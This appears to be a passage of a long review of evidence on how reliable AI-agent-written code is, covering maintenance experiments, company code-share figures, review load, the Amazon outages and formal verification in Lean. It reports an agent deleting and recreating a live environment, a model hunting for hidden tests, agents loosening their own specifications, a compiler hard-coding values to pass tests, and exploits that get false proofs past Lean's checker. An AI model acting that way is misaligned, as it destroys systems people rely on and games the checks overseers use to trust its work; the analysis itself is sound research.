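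Agents did worse when they built on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, and the average was about four points for bug fixes and eight for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Across all models, the two starting points led to different outcomes 454 times, and the human code led to success in 64.3% of those cases.

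The agent's changes to how functions checked their inputs or handled errors predicted the difference better than standard measures of the rewritten functions' complexity, which didn't explain it. For instance, a human-written function might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version carried on with an empty value. Such changes multiplied the odds that only the human version would lead to success by 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). They are the same kind of fault as CCMenu's empty token, and the existing tests hadn't caught them.

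But when the researchers had another model trace individual failures, it linked only about a fifth directly to such a change. The comparison may also favour human code. The original programmers wrote both the human functions and the tests for the next change, so the tests may rely on details the agent had no reason to reproduce. The models may also have seen the human code in training, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests.

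### When people make the next change

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find AI-assisted code harder to change. In late 2024 they had 76 participants add a feature to a Java web application, 39 with an AI assistant and 37 without. They then randomly assigned those solutions to 75 new participants to extend without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers.

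The second group took about as long whichever kind of code they received, and the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting code. Their analysis suggests that any improvement from AI use was small at most and highly uncertain. In the first phase, people with an assistant finished 30.7% faster at the median, but that comparison wasn't randomised because the researchers took participants' preferences into account.

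The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and a 17% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. The participants also made only one change to a small application, and several called the task simplistic.

The result also provides little evidence about code that agents write on their own, because most of the assistants completed lines of code or answered questions, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Patel and colleagues didn't test people working on agent code either, because that would have required recruiting many developers.

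### Whether internal quality still matters

Programmers have traditionally kept code tidy so that other people can understand it. Doernenburg argues that tidiness still matters when agents do the maintenance, because agents also struggle with complicated code, and that without careful oversight they make later changes harder for everyone. An opposing argument is that tidiness matters less if agents maintain the code, and that a team can have a program rewritten whenever it becomes too messy.

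Some of the SlopCodeBench results support the first view. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). GPT-5.5's cleaner code passed every test at 18 checkpoints instead of 29, but each prompt was run only once, so part of that gap may be luck. Each checkpoint also cost only a few dollars, so a twofold increase matters much less than it would for a human team.

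Program length predicted results at the next checkpoint better than erosion did. Its correlation was −0.212 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.502 with its cost. Length may not be the cause, because longer programs tend to come from later checkpoints, which may be harder anyway. Still, a team that wants to keep changes cheap probably has more reason to worry about unnecessary code than about a few complicated functions.

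Patel and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for Doernenburg's side, because it compares the same change on two versions of the code. It suggests agent code makes later work harder for agents, by a few percentage points in most cases. But the clearest cause they found was altered behaviour that no test covered, and tidying the code wouldn't necessarily fix that.

Rewriting doesn't avoid this problem either. Bun's port was quick and cheap, and the agents could check their work against an extensive test suite and the old program, but the port still changed some behaviour that no test covered. A team that rewrites the booking program from its specification and tests could easily get the order of dates wrong again.

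None of these experiments tests whether messy code makes faults harder to find. Researchers could plant the same faults in a tidy and a messy version of a program, then compare how many faults people and agents find in each.

### A trial over a hundred changes

All of this evidence covers short sequences of changes. Patel and colleagues studied two steps, SlopCodeBench has at most eight, and SWE-CI stops after 20 rounds. A popular product may go through thousands of changes. In one study that Borg and colleagues cite, open-source projects that adopted Cursor produced more complex code, but such studies can't randomly assign projects to different methods, so the tool may not be the cause.

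A decisive trial would take a set of applications through the same hundred changes under four policies. Under the first, agents would keep extending their own code. Under the second, they would also clean it up at regular intervals. Under the third, they would rewrite the program every 20 changes, and under the fourth, experienced programmers would maintain it. Researchers would write hidden tests before the trial and vary the order of the changes where possible, so that a difficult change wouldn't always come late. They would record the cost of each change, the regressions it caused, and the program's failures in use.

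At several points, the researchers would also ask fresh agents and people to make the same new change to each version of the code. If the agents succeeded equally often and at similar cost on all four versions, internal quality would matter little for maintenance by agents. People might still find some versions harder to change, which would matter to any team that expects to step in when its agents fail.

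The trial would need about 430 changes under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in regressions from 5% to 10% of changes, even if every change were independent. Changes to the same program aren't independent, so five applications with a hundred changes each would probably be too few.

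## Agent-written code in companies and open-source projects

A company that uses coding agents may merge thousands of changes every month, compared with the few hundred that an experiment can follow. Customers then run the resulting software, so the company's records could show how often agent-written code fails in use. So far, companies have mostly published how much code their agents write.

### What the shares count

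Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated and approved by engineers. That share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google does not seem to have said whether it counts characters, lines or whole changes, which affects the percentage. For code completion, Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* divided the number of characters programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total they accepted and typed themselves. By that measure, AI's share had already reached 50% in 2024.

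Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its production code in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, and Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, doubted an early version of that claim. Anthropic now says the higher figure includes scripts and experimental code. It considers 80% conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and other programs, not people, generated part of the rest.

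Most figures from elsewhere are lower and older. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the figure at about 30% in April 2025 and that Salesforce has given a similar number. It also cites a study in *Science* that used code on GitHub to estimate that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States.

These shares don't measure how often the code fails. If agents write 80% of a company's code and make as many faults per line as people do, they write 80% of its faults. If they make half as many per line, they still write two thirds of the faults. So even if most of last month's bugs came from agents, that doesn't show that agents write worse code. More code also means more faults unless the rate per line falls, and Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

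Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But another copy of Claude judges success by whether the agent finished the job without needing correction, so faults that appear later aren't counted. Anthropic also gives a more useful figure, on failures in use. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic chose this example, however, and gives no overall failure rate from before and after its engineers handed most of the code-writing to Claude.

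### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of agents inside one company. The unnamed company sells software to businesses and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The researchers, none of whom worked there, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

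By the last month, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. Using its own labels, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI by then.

To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. This method is called difference-in-differences. If a new user goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, a 25% gain. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026, with most of the gain building up over months of use. The size is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two stricter methods gave average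 gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the average reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
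| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may still have read the code they approved without comment, but they had half as much time for each change. Near the end, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

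Automated review may make up for part of the loss. Anthropic, which also describes human review as a bottleneck, ran its Claude reviewer over old changes to its code. The reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs. The company doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and engineers soon stop reading a tool's comments if too many are false alarms.

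### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if stretched reviewers had let many more faults through. He and colleagues rightly take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because when a change stops a product from starting, somebody notices within hours and undoes it.

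The revert rate is a much poorer guide to less obvious faults. A change is reverted only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. A team that is too busy to review code properly may also be too busy to find and trace these faults.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 proposed changes contain a fault. Reviewers catch 50 of them, the other 50 reach the product, and the team later reverts one in five of those, or 10. A year later, the reviewers are overloaded and catch only 20 of 100 faults, so 80 reach the product. The team now reverts one in eight, often because an agent can write a quick repair instead. There are still 10 reverts, although the number of faults that reach users has risen by 60%.

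Growth in the number of pull requests also hides faults that take time to appear. If faults take six months to surface and the number of pull requests doubles in that time, this month's reverts come from a period with half as many pull requests. Dividing them by this month's pull requests therefore gives half the true revert rate. Even if the rate stays constant, 3.1 times as many changes bring 3.1 times as many reverts.

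In the study, after the target was set, pull requests labelled as AI-authored were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. This result is less favourable to AI than it looks, because it doesn't measure how often AI-authored pull requests were later undone. Programmers can create a revert on GitHub with one click, so they have little reason to ask an agent for one.

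The researchers also checked whether AI-authored pull requests were followed by more bug fixes. In the seven days after one was merged, the developer who opened it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after other pull requests. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that these developers were mostly busier. The check would miss a fix written by a colleague, and it doesn't show whether a fix concerned the same files.

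Less reassuringly, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. On those estimates, fixes grew from about 14% of pull requests to about 20%. Agents may have been creating more bugs, or developers may have used agents to clear a backlog of old ones. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which made their fixes easier for the researchers to recognise. The company's list of reported bugs could separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't have it.

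### More code, but few more releases

Pull requests need further work before they become software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's internal data to see when they adopted AI tools. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

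The table gives the combined effect of adopting automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the stages that still depend on people, such as review and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is

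*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the code that arrives from the AI-assisted stage and *H* is the human work done on it. If both start at 1, *Y* is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

This fits what happened to reviewers at the company with the doubling target, but the pattern could have other causes. Many projects publish releases on a fixed schedule and may be putting more into each one. Some of the extra code may not be worth releasing.

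The researchers then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Releases of new apps have increased since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and more new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the apps are poor or people haven't discovered them yet. They had only ratings and downloads, which don't measure quality directly.

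Low use also makes reliability harder to judge. An app that fails once in a hundred uses will probably produce no complaints if only twenty people ever open it. Much of the new software may therefore have a clean record because hardly anyone has run it.

### Cursor in open-source projects

Open-source code is public, so researchers can examine it as well as count it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) identified 806 GitHub projects with a Cursor settings file and used the file's date to tell when each project adopted the tool. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor, chosen partly by their activity over the previous six months.

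In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as would otherwise have been expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from static analysis, in which a tool looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers also found that the accumulated warnings and complexity slowed later work.

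A growing project will usually collect more warnings even if its code is no worse, and a warning doesn't necessarily mean the software will fail. Growth is less likely to explain all of the increase in complexity, because complexity still rose when the researchers accounted for how fast each project was developing. Neither result measures how often users ran into faults, and the earlier maintenance experiments showed that complexity only weakly predicts whether an agent's next change will work.

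The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so the results describe early agents. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors. The settings file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but not which lines Cursor wrote. Some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller than the effect of AI as a whole.

In the company study, by contrast, developers' output was still rising nine months after they first used AI. Better models, paid staff or newer code may explain the difference. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in the company's repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

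Popescu and colleagues, as cited by He and colleagues, found that agent-written code churns more after a project accepts it, meaning that someone later rewrites or removes more of it. Churn could point to faults, but it could also come from ordinary development in young projects. To separate the two, researchers have to start from a known fault, find the lines that caused it, and look up who or what wrote them.

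### Who reads open-source changes

Open-source code also seems to be getting less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) draws on between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, 17% showed traces of AI, which is a minimum because many programmers leave none. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and this rate has hardly changed since early 2024. For AI pull requests, it was typically about eight percentage points lower.

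That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. The review rate among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines also fell for every kind of pull request. Reviewers may be paying less attention or leaving routine remarks to automated tools.

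*On Autopilot?* (2026) found far less review. Of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI, 79% had received no review or comment from anyone else. The two results can't both describe open source as a whole, and they most likely differ because they cover different projects. A project with one maintainer, for example, has nobody else to review the code, with or without AI. More worryingly, *On Autopilot?* also found that AI-assisted changes from people with little stake in a project were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

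### The Amazon outages

Production incidents look like more direct evidence than warnings or reverts, because an outage is plainly a failure. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported in February that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" (recounted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). The newspaper also reported that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that nobody had to approve their changes (summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*).

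Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said that an engineer's role had been set up with the wrong access and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage.

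The two accounts of the December outage mostly agree about what happened. An agent took a destructive step that its permissions allowed. The accounts disagree about whether to call the step or the permissions the cause, though neither alone would have done any harm. Gizmodo objects that although a person could have made the same mistake, an agent made it. That is a fair answer to Amazon, but it doesn't show that agents are more dangerous than engineers. For that we would need to know how many times each had worked with such permissions and how often each had destroyed something. AWS wrote an internal report on the incident but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

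In March 2026 the dispute turned to Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept customers from paying or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but the later one omitted this. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

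Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Without the incident reports, outsiders can't tell whether the deleted phrase was an embarrassing truth or an error in a draft.

When people say AI caused an outage, they may mean that an agent wrote faulty code, ran a harmful command, or misled an engineer. Only faulty code is direct evidence of how reliable agent-written software is. The December reports describe a harmful command, and Amazon's account of what happened in March describes bad advice, so both cases are better evidence about permissions and supervision than about code.

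Four incidents are also too few to show that AI made outages more likely. If AI tools played some part in a hypothetical 30% of all changes at Amazon, there would be a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one of four incidents involved them, even if the tools had no effect on the risk of an outage.

Public databases of AI incidents don't solve this problem. They depend on the same press reports, so the number of entries partly reflects the amount of press coverage. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), whose summary is machine-written, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized" and counts at least two outages. But the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed the changes, and Amazon denies the second outage. The AI Incident Database at least lists Amazon's reply beside the press articles.

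### Why records of use can mislead

Reporting distorts the evidence in both directions. The press covers failures that may be linked to AI but usually ignores similar ones caused by a tired engineer. But companies that sell or promote coding agents have reasons to describe a failure as human error, and most failures in internal tools never become public.

Developers also choose which tasks to give to agents, which can distort comparisons with people. For example, agents and people might both introduce faults in 1% of easy changes and 10% of hard ones. If agents made 900 easy changes and 100 hard ones, 19 of their 1,000 changes would be faulty. If people made 100 easy changes and 900 hard ones, 91 of theirs would be. People would then appear nearly five times as unreliable despite being equally skilled. Agents can also appear less reliable than they are if a team gives them the tedious old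 code that nobody understands.

People fix agent-written code before merging it, so merged code overstates the quality of what the agent first wrote. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and in a real project many of those would be corrected or abandoned before they reached users. At the company with the doubling target, AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones after the target was announced. A good record under these conditions reflects the work of both agents and reviewers, so a company can't use it to predict results without reviewers. Many companies are gradually removing them.

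Missing labels tend to hide differences between agents' code and people's. The company's tool records listed 113 developers as never having used AI, but 36 of them had written at least one pull request with the AI label. If agents' changes were faulty 2% of the time and people's 1%, and a third of the changes in the "human" group were unlabeled agent changes, that group's fault rate would appear as 1.33%. Agents would then seem 1.5 times as likely as people to cause a fault, when the true ratio is two.

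Finally, some faults surface late. The company's use of AI rose most steeply after November 2025, and the study ended in April 2026, so much of the agent-written code was under six months old. Bun's team was still fixing regressions in ordinary features almost four months after it merged the Rust port. This age gap makes it hard to compare agent code fairly with older human code. Counting only the faults found this month favors the human code, because years of repair have already removed many of its faults, while counting every fault ever found favors the agent code, because its faults have had less time to surface.

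### Records that would help

A company could correct for most of this with records it already keeps or could easily start keeping. For each change, it would note from the tools' logs which lines an agent wrote, what kind of task it was, and how long a person spent reviewing it. For each failure in use, it would trace the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. It would also count how often people ran the feature, because five failures in ten million uses is a lower failure rate than two in one million, despite the larger number of incidents.

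Anthropic is well placed to publish such figures because it already attributes its code line by line and has examined the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Even a table breaking down those bugs by the author, age and amount of code would be more informative than the 80% share.

It is getting harder to compare agent-written code fairly with code written by people. Where agents write 90% of changes, the 10% that people write are likely to be unusual. The best solution is to choose tasks that either could do, assign them to agents or people at random, review all the code the same way, and follow the results for a year.

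Such a trial is feasible for common faults. If 1% of human changes cause a failure, a trial needs about 7,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could have gathered enough within a few months, even though changes to the same program aren't independent. Serious outages are much rarer. If one human change in 10,000 causes one, detecting the same relative increase would take about 780,000 changes in each group, so companies would have to pool their records.

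## Programs that agents also prove correct

Even a company with perfect records learns about a fault only after the software has failed. Formal verification is an attempt to rule out faults beforehand, for every possible input, with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. For decades, engineers used it on very little software because writing the proofs took far more work than writing the programs, but agents can now write the proofs too.

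### A sorting function that returns nothing

Formal verification starts with a specification written in logic. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, an obvious requirement is that the output be in order:

for every list *L*, and any positions *i* < *j* in sort(*L*), the number at *i* is no greater than the number at *j*.

A test checks a sorting function on one list, while a proof covers every list. Suppose the function takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest, and puts the number back just before the first larger one. An empty list is already in order. If the function correctly orders every list of *n* numbers, it also orders every list of *n* + 1, because inserting a number in the right place keeps an ordered list in order. It therefore orders lists of any length.

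A person or an agent writes this argument in a language such as Lean, which can express both programs and proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author.

Someone still has to read the specification. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list also meets the requirement above, because an empty list has no two numbers out of order. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this, but the function would be useless.

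We could also require the output to have the same length as the input and to contain the same numbers. The function could then still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The repaired specification has to count:

for every list *L*, sort(*L*) is in order, and every number occurs exactly as often in sort(*L*) as in *L*.

Only one output now satisfies the specification for each list of numbers.

### De Moura's case for proof

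Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that code nobody has time to read should be proved correct. When agents' code is good enough most of the time, he writes, people stop reviewing it carefully, which leaves only the checks that missed Heartbleed, a serious fault in the OpenSSL encryption library, for two years. An agent can also fit its code to any fixed set of tests, but de Moura argues that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs.

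Cost was always the obstacle to proving programs correct, and de Moura thinks agents are removing it. Engineers would spend their time on specifications, which he considers easier to write than fast code. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification, and the agent then writes a faster version and proves that the two always give the same answer.

Code that comes with a proof is appealing because reviewers would have much less to read. They could concentrate on the specification, and the length of the program would matter much less.

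Proof can also rule out faults that ordinary tests miss. De Moura's example is encryption code that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. The output is always correct, so the tests pass, but an attacker who measures the running time can learn about the key. A proof that the running time doesn't depend on the key would rule out this fault, if someone thought to require it.

De Moura has an interest here, since he wants engineers to build this verified software in Lean or something like it. He also underrates testing in one of his examples. He writes that Anthropic's C compiler hard-codes values to pass its tests and will not generalize, but Regehr needed only random testing and a few small fixes to make it handle new random programs. De Moura's argument is much stronger for aircraft software, because testing cannot show that failure rates are as low as required.

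### Six CPU-years of attacks on CompCert

The best historical evidence that proofs prevent faults comes from CompCert, a C compiler that people wrote years before language models could help. Its core has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code requires.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with Csmith, their generator of random C programs. In about six years of processor time, they found no miscompilation caused by the proved optimization stages. They did find faults that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, but these were in unproved parts of the compiler. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post about a later case, places them in the front end, which reads the C source and prepares it for the later stages.

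The location of the faults is more persuasive than their number. The proved stages included optimization, a common source of miscompilation, yet the faults were all in unproved parts of the compiler. CompCert's developers may have been unusually careful, but care alone would not explain this pattern.

Yang and colleagues still thought that verified compilers needed testing, because the proof relies on formal descriptions of C and of the processor, which are complicated and can contain mistakes. Parsers, libraries and the code that reads files usually remain outside the proof. Csmith's programs also left out many features of C.

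### lean-zip's proofs

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library. De Moura's essay describes the work, which produced lean-zip. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean and ran it against zlib's existing tests. It then proved theorems about the code with minimal human guidance, and went on to develop a faster version, with the aim of proving it equivalent to the first.

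Its main theorem states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original data. Claude needed some size limit to finish the proof. The limit has no practical purpose, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

Taken alone, this theorem has the same weakness as the first specification of the sorting function. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas a decompression program must handle damaged and malicious files from elsewhere. lean-zip has other theorems, including some about the compression format, and it passed zlib's tests, which functions that return their input unchanged would presumably fail. Together these are good evidence that lean-zip works, but some of that evidence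 comes from testing rather than proof.

### Where lean-zip failed

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in April 2026 in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip. The agent received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In nearly 106 million runs, they found two faults, both outside what Claude had proved.

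One was in `Archive.lean`, which reads ZIP archives for lean-zip and had no theorems. An archive records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking that number against the actual file size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the number first.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on for jobs such as reserving memory. To store *n* bytes, the function `lean_alloc_sarray` reserved *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The total was a 64-bit number, so it wrapped round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total came out as 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and could write far more data than they could hold. Attackers use this kind of fault to take over programs.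 The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. lean-zip's proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

The same missing size check let a malicious archive reach both faults. De Moura expects verified components to fit together safely because each is proved to meet a shared specification. In lean-zip, one unverified component passed a bad number to another, and the proofs about compression couldn't prevent that.

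The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, whereas zlib has a long history of them. The proofs explain only part of this result, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in unproved code. The blogger also doesn't report comparing the decompressed data with another program's output, so the fuzzing might have missed wrong answers. Yang and colleagues did check CompCert's answers, so their result is better evidence that proof makes code more reliable.

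### Proofs that fool the checker

All of this depends on the kernel being correct. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the fault to get any theorem accepted, true or false.

Days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, he had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain data types. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the mistake. In September they fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a false theorem, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models.

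One such fault is enough to undermine everything, because any statement follows logically from a contradiction, including "this sorting function is correct".

Programmers are very unlikely to trigger these faults by accident. The three from September all require a deliberately constructed input. The danger is that an agent looking for a way around a difficult proof, much as GPT-5.6 Sol looked for hidden tests in METR's evaluation, could find a fault in the checker and use it to game the proof.

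Lean's developers want several independent checkers, so that a false proof has to pass all of them. They list kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. This helps, but different versions can share a fault, as with the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The Rust checker, nanoda, also accepted a false proof based on one of the September faults. The fault behind the Collatz "disproof" did not affect nanoda, but Lean's developers note that Kumar could combine it with an unrelated fault in nanoda to get a false proof past both checkers.

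Some proofs also rely on more than the kernel. To save time, Lean can settle a fact by running compiled code, and the proof then depends on the compiler too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for cutting up text that returned empty text under Lean's logic but the whole text when compiled. The security firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and its list for this one showed the reliance on the compiler, but someone who looked only for the tick that marks a finished proof would have missed it.

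### Compilers that agents tried to prove

Agents have completed several proofs larger than a textbook exercise. In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026), ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and five proved optimizations in about 7,400 lines. De Moura didn't touch the code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using AI to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for the compiler CertiRocq.

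A compiler for a widely used language is harder. In the Basis experiment, four Claude Code agents spent 14 days on a compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run. They worked in Lean and were supposed to prove the compiler correct, but they left part of it unproved, and the researchers call the result unverified.

Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a project that got further. Paradigm, an investment firm, wants a verified compiler for Solidity, the main language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain. A bug in an existing compiler had led to a theft of more than $50 million in 2023. Agents, mostly running GPT-5.6, built the back end, which translates an intermediate language called Yul into the code that Ethereum runs, and proved it correct. They worked for about 1,700 hours and cost roughly $150,000.

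The proof shows that whenever the back end compiles a Yul program, the compiled version gives the same outputs as the original. It doesn't show that the back end can compile every valid program, so a compiler that rejected everything would also satisfy it. Paradigm uses tests withheld from the agents to check whether the back end compiles valid programs.

The proof also leaves out gas, the fee that Ethereum charges for computation, so it does not rule out a program failing to finish because it needs too much gas. The compiled programs are almost three times as long as those from the standard compiler, which makes them more expensive to install.

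The front end, which would translate Solidity into Yul, didn't exist when Paradigm published its account. One reason is that Solidity has no official formal specification. The agents wrote one, and Paradigm expects it to differ from the real language in ways nobody has noticed. It is offering a public challenge to find those differences.

According to Paradigm, no person read or wrote any of the code, but people did make important decisions. The agents had to revise the specification as they worked, and people judged which revisions were acceptable, because agents left to decide this tended to drift from the goal or make it easier. When agents spent days trying to make the proof cover every possible state of the outside world, people also suggested a more general theorem, which turned out to be easier to prove.

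### Success rates by proof language

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) report success rates for much smaller programs. Vericoding is their term for having a model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They tested nine models in Dafny, Lean and Verus, which works with Rust code, generally with five attempts per task. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in much of the proof, while a Lean proof usually needs more explicit steps.

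| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model | 172 tasks translated into all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 95.9% |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 77.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |

The last column also counts a task as solved if any model solved it. The languages rank in the same order there, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain all the difference between them. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did badly in Lean because their Lean training was mostly about mathematics. A person writing Lean also gets constant feedback on the state of a proof, while these models got it at most a few times per task.

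The rates are out of date, and they were changing quickly even when they were measured. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program is given and the model only has to complete the proof, the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. Bursuc and colleagues give the later figure as 96% in their summary, but that combines the successes of several models.

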